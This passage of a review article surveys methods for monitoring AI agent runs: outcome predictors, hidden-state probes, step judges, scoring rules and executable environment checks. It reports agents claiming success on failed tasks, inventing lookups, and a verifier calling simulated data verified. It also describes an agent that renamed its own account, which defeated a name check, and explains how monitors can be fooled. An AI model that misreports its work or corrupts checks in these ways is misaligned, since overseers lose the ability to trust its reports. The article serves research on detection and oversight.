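Fail-Fast saved the most tokens with every model, although it was trained only on runs by Qwen3.6-27B. With Qwen3.5-9B, it caught no more failures than the step count, but it stopped runs earlier. It still missed at least about two-thirds of the failures. About a quarter of the Qwen3.6-27B runs it stopped would have succeeded. Allowing false alarms on 25% of successful runs raised the share of that model's failures it caught to 68.3%. All these results come from one benchmark and one harness.

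Stopping a run saves tokens but doesn't complete the task, so Wang and colleagues also tested restarts with the same model. The new attempt began without the old history but could inspect, apply or discard the old run's edits. With Qwen3.6-27B and the looser threshold, restarting this way raised the share of tasks solved from 66.6% to 71.8% and used 43.8% more tokens. Restarting from scratch solved only 66.8%. Among runs stopped by a false alarm, 27.5% failed when restarted from scratch, compared with 8.8% when the edits were available.

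### Token probabilities over the whole run

Token-level confidence at a single step can fail to reflect an earlier mistake, but changes in confidence over a run may be more informative. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) propose Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that a run succeeds from 48 features of its token probabilities and shape. The features cover how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, the first and last steps, and the length of the run.

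They tested it on eight benchmarks, mostly question answering, with GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and four open-weight models. The table compares a version that keeps only the useful features against the average token probability at the last step, after a standard rescaling.

| Benchmark | Calibration error, last step | Calibration error, whole run | AUROC, last step | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
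| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.436 | 0.031 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

The features from the whole run improved both measures on all three benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error fell sharply while the AUROC barely changed. A predictor can get this result by learning the overall success rate without learning much about which runs succeed, like Monitor X in the first section.

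The probabilities also depended on the benchmark used for training. A predictor trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an AUROC of 0.645 on Humanity's Last Exam, almost the same as one trained on that exam, but its calibration error was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for the other. A predictor trained on seven benchmarks together had a lower calibration error on GAIA, the eighth, than one trained on GAIA itself (0.118 compared with 0.142), but also a lower AUROC (0.647 compared with 0.686). All these scores use finished runs. The strongest single feature on a benchmark most often described the first or last step, and the last step is not available to a monitor while the run is in progress.

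### Models that judge each step

A language model can judge whether each action was correct instead of predicting the result. Fan and colleagues tested 20 judges on their 1,000 labelled runs from five agent models, including Qwen3-4B and GPT-5. Each step's label was 1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was harmful. After an error, every step that depended on it also received −1 until the agent corrected the error or moved to an unrelated part of the task.

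The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps but found the first error in only 65.8% of runs. Once an error has spread, a judge can label later steps correctly by recognising its consequences, without finding where it began. The table shows how often three of the judges identified the first error correctly, which for a run with no errors means reporting none.

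| | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agent steps per run | 3.6 | 6.5 | 10.4 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 70.4% | 65.2% | 64.0% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 69.2% | 49.2% | 54.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 38.0% |

All three judges did worse on GAIA than on HotpotQA, which has shorter and easier runs. The best judge declined a little further as runs became longer, but the other two did better on τ²-bench than on GAIA. The benchmarks differ in the kind of task as well as in length, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length. The judges also received complete runs. Finding the first error while a run is in progress should be harder, because the error's consequences have not yet appeared.

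Step judgements can still add to outcome predictions. Fan and colleagues had judges choose among eight attempts at each GAIA task. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning reached 56.6% accuracy when it judged only the final result and 64.2% when it also used its step labels to choose among the promising attempts. The other four judges improved too, by 1.9 to 15 points.

### Scoring a sequence of probabilities

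A monitor that produces an estimate at every step needs a test that covers every estimate. AUROC usually takes one number per run and, as with Monitor Z, ignores the scale of the numbers. If a monitor changes every probability p to 0.9 + 0.1p, its AUROC stays the same, but a run with a 10% chance of success now appears to have a 91% chance. Computing AUROC separately at each step would not detect this either, even if the monitor distorted the scale differently at every step.

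Reducing the sequence of probabilities to one number before checking them can also give a better score to a monitor that reports false probabilities. In their work on AUQ, Zhang and colleagues scored runs by their last, average or lowest confidence. Suppose a fair coin toss at step 2 decides whether a run succeeds. A calibrated monitor reports 0.5 at step 1 and then 1 or 0. Its lowest confidence is 0.5 in a successful run and 0 in a failed one, so its average squared error is 0.125. A monitor that always reports 1 at step 1 and then the correct outcome has a lowest confidence of 1 or 0, so its error is zero.

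Raghu and colleagues propose the Trajectory Proper Score, which compares the estimate at every step with the final result:

TPS = Σ wₜ × S(Fₜ, Y), summed over all steps t.

Fₜ is the reported chance of success. In the logarithmic version, S is log Fₜ if the run succeeds and log(1 − Fₜ) if it fails, so a higher score is better. The weights wₜ = 2(T − t + 1)/(T(T + 1)) add up to 1 and are larger for earlier steps. For a three-step run, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

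If the run fails after a monitor reported 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is −0.48. The inflated reports, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91, score −2.79. Raghu and colleagues prove that a monitor maximises its expected score only by reporting the true probability at every step. This holds because, for any prefix, the expected value of S is highest at the true probability, and every weight is positive, so a false report at one step cannot raise the expected total.

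They tested the difference with Gemma 4 31B on 201 runs of τ²-bench. The model's verbal confidence was almost always between 0.90 and 1.00. Recalibration corrected the scale of the confidence without adding information, so it raised the Trajectory Proper Score by 5.67 but changed the AUROC by only 0.010. The recalibrated score was just 0.008 above that of a monitor that always reports the average success rate.

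Some runs reach a step limit before their result is known, and leaving them out can bias the test. On WebShop, 145 of the 308 runs that Raghu and colleagues analysed reached the limit, and these were about three times as long as the completed runs. The exact correction requires the probability that each unfinished run would have succeeded, which researchers can estimate by continuing the run many times. The correction also assumes that the limit is unrelated to how well the run was going. A monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail breaks this assumption, so once it is in use, the runs that finish are no longer a fair sample for testing or retraining it.

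## The proposal to read failure from hidden activations

A predictor that reads only the transcript must interpret the agent's situation from scratch. The model running the agent has already processed the same text, and its output may reflect only part of what it computed. Several research groups have therefore trained probes to predict failure from the model's activations.

### What a probe reads

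A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and every layer of the model updates that list. A *linear probe* takes the hidden state h from one layer at one token, multiplies each number by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b),

where σ is the logistic function. If h is (2, −1), the weights are (0.5, −1) and b is −1, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and p is 0.73. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, such as runs that failed or succeeded, and leave the language model unchanged.

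Researchers also have to choose which layer, token and step to read. For agents, they commonly read the last token of an action, whose hidden state can depend on the whole history up to that point. The middle layers often work best, perhaps because the last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

In the earlier file example, the agent overlooked the line reporting that the move had failed, and the probability of its next action stayed at 0.98. The hidden states after that line might still differ from those after a successful move, even if the difference doesn't change the next word. If so, a probe could learn to detect the difference.

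Hidden states are computed from the text, so they cannot hold information that the text lacks. The probe's advantage is that the model has already done much of the interpretation. A probe trained on one model's runs can also learn which situations that model handles badly.

But a probe learns anything that helps to predict its labels, including the length of the run.

### Probes that read the task before the work starts

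Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted whether a model would succeed before it began its answer. They tested single maths and coding questions, not agent runs. Their probe uses the hidden activation at one of the last tokens of the prompt, after the question. They chose the layer and token on validation data and compared the probe with two baselines, one based only on the question's words and the other only on its length.

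The table shows results for gpt-oss-20b at three reasoning settings. A question counts as solved if the most common of five answers is right. The other columns give AUROC averaged over three sets of maths questions.

| Reasoning setting | Questions solved | Linear probe | Small neural network on the same activations | Words in the question | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
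| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe beat both baselines at every reasoning setting but became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer. One explanation is that long reasoning changes which questions the model gets right, in ways that its activations before it starts reasoning do not reflect. The averages are also noisy, because one of the three sets has only 30 questions and the model failed only two of them at the high setting. A test on 2,975 competition questions showed the same decline more reliably. The rank correlation between the probe's prediction and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one.

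On the same competition questions, probes on the activations predicted how hard people find a question much better than they predicted the model's own chance of success. The correlations with human difficulty were 0.83 to 0.87 across the models tested.

A probe of this kind can help choose a model for each question. Using one probe per model, Lugoloobi and colleagues matched the accuracy of their best model on the MATH benchmark at about 70% lower cost. But the probe cannot detect a run going wrong, because every attempt at a question starts from the same activations and gets the same score, so its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5.

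### A cascade that stops runs early

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from three small open-weight models while they worked as agents in TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop. Each model had 800 runs in each environment, with eight attempts at each of 100 TextCraft tasks and four at each of 200 WebShop tasks. A separate linear probe for each of the first six rounds predicted whether the run would fail, using the activations at the last token of the agent's action.

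In TextCraft, the probe's AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, its AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.59, reached 0.90 by round 3 and later exceeded 0.92. For Llama-3.2-3B, the probe was close to chance at first and became informative only after round 2. A predictor that used token probabilities, text length and error messages was barely better than chance in the first round and needed three or four rounds to become informative.

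Ruan and colleagues turned the probes into a cascade of gates, each of which can stop the run. A successful run must pass all six, so controlling the errors of each gate separately isn't enough. If two gates each pass 98% of successful runs, together they pass 98% when they stop the same runs but only 96% when they stop different ones. The cascade therefore has a target for the share of successful runs that must pass every gate, and its thresholds are set as follows:

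1. Each gate gets a budget, such as passing at least 95% of the successful runs that reach it.
2. On 20% of the tasks, the method sets the strictest threshold that meets this budget with 95% statistical confidence. If there are too few successful runs to support that claim, the gate stops nothing. For a 95% budget it needs at least 59, even if all of them pass.
3. On another 20% of the tasks, it tries all 46,656 combinations of six budgets. It keeps those that pass at least two percentage points more successful runs than the target, and chooses the one that saves the most tokens.
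4. The remaining 60% of the tasks measure the result.

The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved. The single gate is the best policy that stops runs at only one round.

| Environment and model | Single gate, 90% target | Cascade, 90% target | Cascade, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 |
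| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 |

These savings come from combining the probes with the behavioural features, but the probes alone did equally well. With a 95% target, the probes alone saved 41.6% for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, compared with 9.9% for the behavioural features.

The share of successful runs that survived was within 2.4 percentage points of the target on average, but individual splits of the data could miss the target. In a separate test on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, the cascade fell below a 90% target in 4 of 20 random splits. A formal guarantee requires a fresh set of successful runs, at least 149 for a 98% target and 299 for a 99% target, and no longer holds if the tasks change.

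In ALFWorld, where the tasks were harder for the agents, the cascade saved 10.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B at a 95% target. It saved only 2.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, which succeeded in 106 of 477 runs, leaving few successes for calibrating the gates.

All attempts at a task were in the same data split, so a probe could not score well by memorising which tasks the model fails. But like Monitor Y in the first section, it could still score well by recognising hard tasks. Stopping runs on those tasks would save tokens, but the probe would not have detected a mistake. Ruan and colleagues report only pooled AUROC, which cannot rule out this explanation, and other probes have fallen to near chance when the task is held fixed.

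### Probes for the state of the code

A probe can also predict facts about the environment, which brings it closer to the belief probes described earlier. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, up to ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 731 in SWE-bench Pro. They collected 22,714 runs with a median length of 52 steps. After every edit they tested the program, and they gave all later tokens that result as a label until the next edit. Probes then learned to predict four properties of the current code:

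- whether it parses or compiles
- whether it passes all the benchmark's tests
- whether it fails fewer tests than at the start
- whether it breaks a test that used to pass

The best AUROC for predicting whether the code passes all tests was 0.83 with Qwen and 0.73 with Laguna. Predictions of whether the code parses were near chance on SWE-bench Verified, where more than 92% of the examples parsed, but reached an AUROC of 0.78 on SWE-bench Pro. AUROC fell to 0.50 when Silva and colleagues shuffled the labels, so the probes were not simply fitting noise.

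That control doesn't rule out simpler signals. The original program always fails the task's tests, so every step before the first edit has the label "failing". A probe could score above chance by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet, or whether the task is easy.

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests k steps later. For Laguna, AUROC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.77 for the current program, 0.55 for the program 25 steps later and 0.52 after 50 steps. On SWE-bench Pro, it fell from 0.82 to 0.65 and then 0.60 at the same intervals. They interpret this as a "latent programming horizon" of about 25 steps, meaning that the activations already encode the results of edits the agent has not yet made.

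The probes could predict later outcomes even if the agent does not plan ahead. The median run has only two edits, so the program is often unchanged 25 steps later. A probe that estimates how likely the model is to solve the task at all would also stay above chance at any distance, which would explain why the curves level off above 0.5. The results are stronger evidence that probes can estimate whether the current code works than that the agent plans ahead.

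### Length, format and difficulty in reasoning chains

Long reasoning before a single answer resembles an agent's run because an early mistake can spoil later steps. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used such reasoning to test which failures a probe detects. They sampled 144,000 solutions to hard maths problems from each of two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They restarted the model from many points in each wrong solution, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. This directly measures the value of each prefix and divides the failures into three kinds.

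Their "confidence probe" is a small transformer that reads the activations of all steps so far and estimates the chance of a correct answer. It misses a wrong solution if its estimate at the last step is at least 50%.

| Kind of failure | Result of restarting the model | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | It almost never succeeds, even from the beginning | 71.7% | 79.7% |
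| Lost midway | It can succeed until a certain step and almost never afterwards | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | It can still succeed from every point tested | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The probe was therefore worst at detecting solutions that could not be rescued. Solutions lost partway through most closely resemble compounding error, and the probe for the 8B model missed about four in five of them. A higher cutoff would catch more of them but would also flag more correct solutions.

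The ranking of failures also depends on how the probe is trained. For the 8B model, the confidence probe gave a solution lost midway a higher chance of being correct than a near miss in 76% of comparisons. Another probe, trained partly on the restart results, did so in only 40%. Both probes read the same activations, so neither ranking can be taken as the model's own ranking of its failures.

The confidence probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's improvement over this classifier was less than 0.05, the minimum that Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to count as evidence that a probe uses information in the activations. When they removed the part of the probe's score that length, difficulty,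 problem source and answer format could predict, its AUROC fell to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model.

Length alone can produce such a signal. Suppose 30 of 100 long solutions are wrong and 10 of 100 short ones are. A probe that detects only whether a solution is long would have an AUROC of 0.66. Answer format can also produce a signal, through grading errors. The grader in this dataset marked some correct yes/no answers as wrong because the model had written "true" or "false", so a probe could score higher by recognising that kind of answer. Correcting the labels changed the results very little here, but such errors could matter more on another dataset.

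Subhnil and colleagues then tried to find the step at which a solution was lost. Their simplest baseline picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. With a fraction of 0.75, for example, it picks step 15 of a 20-step solution. That counts as correct if the true step is between 13 and 17. For the 4B model, this rule was right for 46.9% of 2,289 solutions. A probe trained to find the step, which could read the whole solution, was right for 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points with one training setting and gave no clear gain with the other.

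The activations may still contain the location of the mistake. Labels based on a few restarts per step are noisy, and for about half of the solutions the software took the final step's activations from a token in an earlier step.

### Finding the failing step in a finished transcript

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, had more success with a related task. They used transcripts of failed multi-agent runs in which people had marked the earliest step that caused the failure. A language model that took no part in the run read the transcript, and a linear probe scored each step from the model's activations at that step's last token. The highest-scoring step was the prediction. The table shows the percentage of failing steps identified exactly. For the open-weight models, it gives the result of the best of three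 prompting methods.

| Model reading the transcript | Short transcripts (average 9 steps), asked directly | Short transcripts, probe | Long transcripts (average 29 steps), asked directly | Long transcripts, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3 | 47.6 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2 | 46.0 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.1 | 44.4 | 7.1 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | Not tested | 35.7 | Not tested |
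| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8 | Not tested | 35.7 | Not tested |

The probes identified far more failing steps than the same small models did when asked, though fewer than the two frontier models did. Zheng and colleagues call the difference between the probes and the small models' own answers a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The evidence for the long transcripts is thin, because the percentages correspond to a test set of 28, so 28.6% and 7.1% are eight transcripts and two. The baselines were all prompts, and the result on reasoning chains suggests adding a baseline that uses only the position of each step.

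Finding the failing step is easier than forecasting failure. The probe is applied to runs already known to have failed, and it only has to pick the most suspicious step by comparing the scores of all steps. A live monitor has to decide at each step whether the score is high enough to interrupt the run, without access to later scores or the run's outcome. Setting the threshold for interrupting requires successful runs to measure false alarms, and this dataset has none.

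### What a probe needs, and where it transfers

Training a probe requires access to the model's activations. Customers who use a model through an ordinary interface don't have that access, so Zheng and colleagues could only prompt the frontier models. A provider could run probes on its own models, and software for serving open-weight models can already export activations during a run. Ruan and colleagues note that exporting them requires extra storage and processing, which they did not measure.

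The probe also needs labelled runs from the model it will monitor. Ruan and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to recover the cost of collecting the data and training by dividing that cost by the net saving per run. If the data cost as much as 800 ordinary runs and the cascade saves 20% of the cost of each run, the cost is recovered after 4,000 runs, ignoring the cost of monitoring.

Each model needs its own probe, because the numbers in hidden states have different meanings in different models. The best layer also varies. Ruan and colleagues read the 14th layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the 20th of Qwen-2.5-7B and the 28th of Qwen3-1.7B.

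There is some evidence that probes transfer to new tasks with the same model. Silva and colleagues trained probes on one version of SWE-bench and applied them to the other without retraining. Probes that predict whether all tests pass or whether fewer tests fail had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on the version they were trained on. Probes that predict whether the code parses fell to near chance. Both versions consist of repairs to code repositories, and the agents used the same harness, so the change of task is modest. Ruan and colleagues retrained their probes for each environment, and Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on maths works on code.

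## The proposal to rely on environment feedback and executable checks

A probe cannot detect a failure that left no trace in the text the model has read. An external check adds information by running a program or querying the environment. Under this proposal, an agent defers when such a check fails, no matter how confident the agent is.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) argue in *StateAct* for executable checks on agents that operate desktop software. They treat a screenshot as a function of the state of the computer's files and databases, and many states produce the same screenshot. For example, a spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may contain a formula or a typed number. If the task requires a formula, no model can tell from that screenshot whether the agent succeeded, but a program that reads the saved file can.

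The same argument applies to confidence scores, outcome predictors and probes. If two runs have identical histories but leave the environment in different states, any score computed from the history alone must be the same for both.

### Kinds of check

In the earlier file example, an agent has to move a settings file and then point a program to the new folder. Five kinds of check could apply.

| Check | What it tests | In the file example | What it can miss |
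|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | Whether a command reported a problem | The script prints that the move failed | A command that runs cleanly but does the wrong thing |
| Precondition | Whether the next action can work | The file is in the new folder before the agent changes the program | Conditions that nobody listed |
| Expected against actual state | Whether the last action had its intended effect | The folder's contents match what the move should produce | An intention that was wrong |
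| Unit test | Whether a program behaves correctly on chosen inputs | The program starts and loads its settings | Inputs that nobody tested |
| Independent reading of the final state | Whether the saved result satisfies the task | A separate process reads the folder and the program's configuration | A misreading of the task that both processes share |

Error messages are the easiest check to use, but they cover only part of what goes wrong. Wang and colleagues, whose study of failed runs includes the Alex Turner case, cite an experiment with deliberately faulty tools. Agents flagged the error in 91% of trials when the tool reported it openly, but in only 59% when the tool returned a wrong value that looked plausible. *RUIBench* (2026), which tests coding agents that control robots, found that telling agents about failed actions reduced the share of failed runs that ended with a claim of completion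 only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% without improving success.

In the Alex Turner run, the agent wrote "Hi Alex" to a colleague called Mike Chen. A precondition that compared the recipient with the name in the task would have blocked the message. One that only checked whether the directory contained an Alex Turner would have allowed it, partly because the agent had given its own account that name. An agent's earlier actions can therefore corrupt a check as well as the agent's beliefs.

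To compare the expected state with the actual state, the agent can write down both, as in Estimate-Verify-Update, or the harness can query the actual state. The harness's query does not depend on the agent reading the result correctly.

### A state query that catches a confident error

In 1,000 runs of the file example, the agent's next action is wrong 314 times, and its token-level confidence is always 0.98. If the harness listed the new folder before that action and called a person when the file was missing, it would catch the 300 wrong actions that follow a failed move, with no false alarms, and miss the 14 in the other 700 runs. This check has an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.5 for the confidence score. It takes one command, but somebody has to know in advance that the file's location matters.

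Yang and colleagues describe a similar failure in a real agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, that was asked to import 14 events into a calendar. The copy in the downloads folder contained all 14 events, but the calendar's own store contained only 8, so an agent that checked only its own copy would have had no reason to doubt that the import had worked.

StateAct caught the error with a "finish gate", a fresh instance of the model that starts when the agent declares the task finished. The gate receives the task instruction and can access the machine without editing tools, but it can't see the agent's history or reasoning. It has to find the saved result itself, and it ignores files that the agent created as evidence of success. If it rejects the result, the agent gets up to three rounds to fix the problem.

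On the 108 long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, 105 runs reached the gate. The table shows its final verdicts.

| Final verdict | Task fully solved | Task not fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Reject | 1 | 8 |

Eight of the nine rejections were correct, so a rejection is a good reason to call a person. A pass is almost uninformative, because 29% of the passed tasks were fully solved, compared with 28% of all tasks that reached the gate. Yang and colleagues explain that the gate finds missing or misplaced files but usually repeats the agent's mistakes about values, because it works from the same sources and interprets them the same way. In one exception, it found outdated information in one of 40 customer records, and the agent corrected the record from a newer email.

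The final verdicts leave out errors that the agent fixed after an earlier rejection. The gate sent 28 tasks back, and the agent fully solved six of them. Without the gate, the system fully solved 25 tasks instead of 29.

### Self-review without outside information

Earlier research on self-correction drew a similar distinction. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that language models often fail to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without external feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) notes that some gains in earlier work depended on feedback that used the correct answers, and argues that the effect of self-correction varies by task.

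Later results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains both with and without external sources, though the gains were steadier with them. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models verify their own answers and found that how useful this signal was depended on the model and sometimes on the prompt. In several settings, the total log-probability of the answer was a better signal and needed only one pass.

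In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents' self-review on 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second instance of the same model, which could not run code, read the repository and estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished patch. In a variant of the post-patch test, the model was prompted to look for bugs.

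| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Average estimate after seeing the patch | AUROC, before the work | AUROC, after seeing the patch | AUROC, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the patch did not help the reviewer rank the runs. Every score is low, and the differences between columns are not reliable because the 95% intervals extend about 0.12 to 0.15 on either side. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task.

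Looking for bugs lowered the reviewers' estimates of success, which improved calibration. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered them almost equally for good and bad patches, so it didn't help identify which patches would fail. It did help in one case, where a patch added a field to a search query but not to the code that formats the result. The ordinary reviewer gave this patch an 85% chance of success, and the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%. Running the query would have exposed the missing field without any judgement about the code.

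Agents also tend to report success when they have failed. In *RUIBench*, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed runs and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. A fresh judge, shown only the final images that the agent had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had therefore often received enough information to detect the failure. The judge's figures cover only false claims, so they do not show how often it would reject a true one.

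The rate of false claims varies between settings. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which also covers robot control, false success claims made up 15.0% to 34.2% of failed attempts, depending on the configuration. Agents had to state whether they had succeeded and were instructed to stop if they could not proceed, which may have made it easier to admit failure.

### Confidence and rules as triggers

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) directly compared triggers for deference in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*. They wrote 400 synthetic healthcare episodes in which an agent had to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate to a person. Some episodes contained missing, outdated or conflicting information, or a warning sign that arrived late. They tested five open-weight models with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters.

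Their trigger adds up four terms:

R = w₁ × (1 − confidence) + w₂ × C + w₃ × M + w₄ × H.

C, M and H are 1 if a text search finds conflicting information, missing information or a high-risk symptom, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The system escalates when R passes a threshold. The researchers tuned the weights and thresholds on 80 episodes and tested on the other 320, of which 100 required escalation.

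A trigger that used only the model's verbal confidence changed no decisions for any of the five models. The full trigger cut the rate of missed escalations from 32–97% to 12–24%. Rules that ignored confidence did as well as the full trigger for four models and better for the fifth, so including confidence gave no consistent benefit.

The benefit depends on the cost of a missed escalation. Zheng and colleagues gave one point for each correct decision and subtracted one for an unnecessary escalation and five for a missed one. For the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, the totals were as follows:

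- Without the trigger, the model escalated correctly 68 times, correctly refrained 216 times, escalated unnecessarily 4 times and missed 32 cases, which makes 68 + 216 − 4 − 160 = 120 points.
- With it, the counts were 76, 204, 16 and 24, which makes 76 + 204 − 16 − 120 = 144 points.

If we deduct one point for either mistake, the totals are 248 without the trigger and 240 with it, so the rules make this model slightly worse.

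The rules were also brittle. When the researchers replaced 30 trigger phrases with paraphrases, the rules' detection rate fell from 100% to zero. One rule matched "arm" and "numb" inside "pharmacy, lot number". These rules search text and do not query an environment, so the study is only a partial test of external checks. It shows that a check can look reliable on the cases it was written for and fail when the wording changes.

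### Where errors entered 95 failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues examine which controls could have reached each error in 95 failed runs. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a collection of failures on question-answering tasks, and 7 from a smaller collection that includes programming tasks. For each run, Claude identified the earliest fault whose consequences led to the failure.

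| What the agents were doing when the fault entered | Runs |
|---|---|
| Carrying out an action | 34 |
| Planning or choosing an action | 24 |
| Receiving the task | 13 |
| Interpreting a result | 10 |
| Verifying work | 9 |
| Recovering from a problem | 4 |
| Finishing | 1 |

In 40 runs, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In 25, an agent invented something, such as a lookup it had never performed. In 10, it misread or dropped an observation. Ten of the 13 faults at the start occurred because a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task. Checking the team's answer against the task it received would have found nothing wrong.

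Agents usually ignored the evidence against an error. In 41 of the 68 runs that contained such evidence, an agent received it and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to problems in 34, usually by replanning or retrying. No response fully removed the false belief or other error, so the same problem often came back in another form.

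The next table shows how many runs each control would have reached, according to the annotator, and how often it was the most direct control.

| Control | Runs reached | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract that fixes goals and limits at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
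| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Runtime rules on actions | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Keeping untrusted data from directing actions | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoints | 1 (1%) | 0 |

Environment checks and tests together could have caught errors in at most 61 runs, or 64%. Many other errors were in the plan or the task description, which querying the environment does not test. These figures are judgements about finished transcripts, since nobody reran the agents with the checks and tests in place. The sample also has no successful runs in which to count false alarms.

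Claude's annotations have some independent support. Human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in the 88 Who&When runs, and Claude chose the same step in 40 of them, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11.

A judge is most useful when it reads something the agent did not use. If two checks each miss 20% of errors independently, together they miss 4%. If they rely on the same faulty document, they may miss the same 20%. Wang and colleagues cite a study of systems that approve payments, in which counting independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments and counting votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

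### What a restore cannot undo

When a check fails late, recovery depends on how much the agent can undo. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

In 92 of the runs, no action involved a shared or outside system, so the sample provides little evidence about irreversible effects. In the Alex Turner run, restoring the agent's memory would have left the account renamed. An agent that pays an invoice and then returns to an earlier checkpoint may pay again, because the checkpoint has no record of the payment. Software usually prevents this by attaching a unique key to each request so that the server can recognise a repeat. But a language model writes each request afresh,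 so the second may differ from the first and carry a different key.

Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks that measure how often agents duplicate actions. In LIMBO, frontier models repeated a write that was already in progress or had been delivered again in 56% to 74% of episodes. Putting a key on every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In UndoBench, simply retrying after losing a confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. A missing reply does not show that a request failed, so the agent should query the service to check whether it succeeded before retrying.

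### Tasks without a good check

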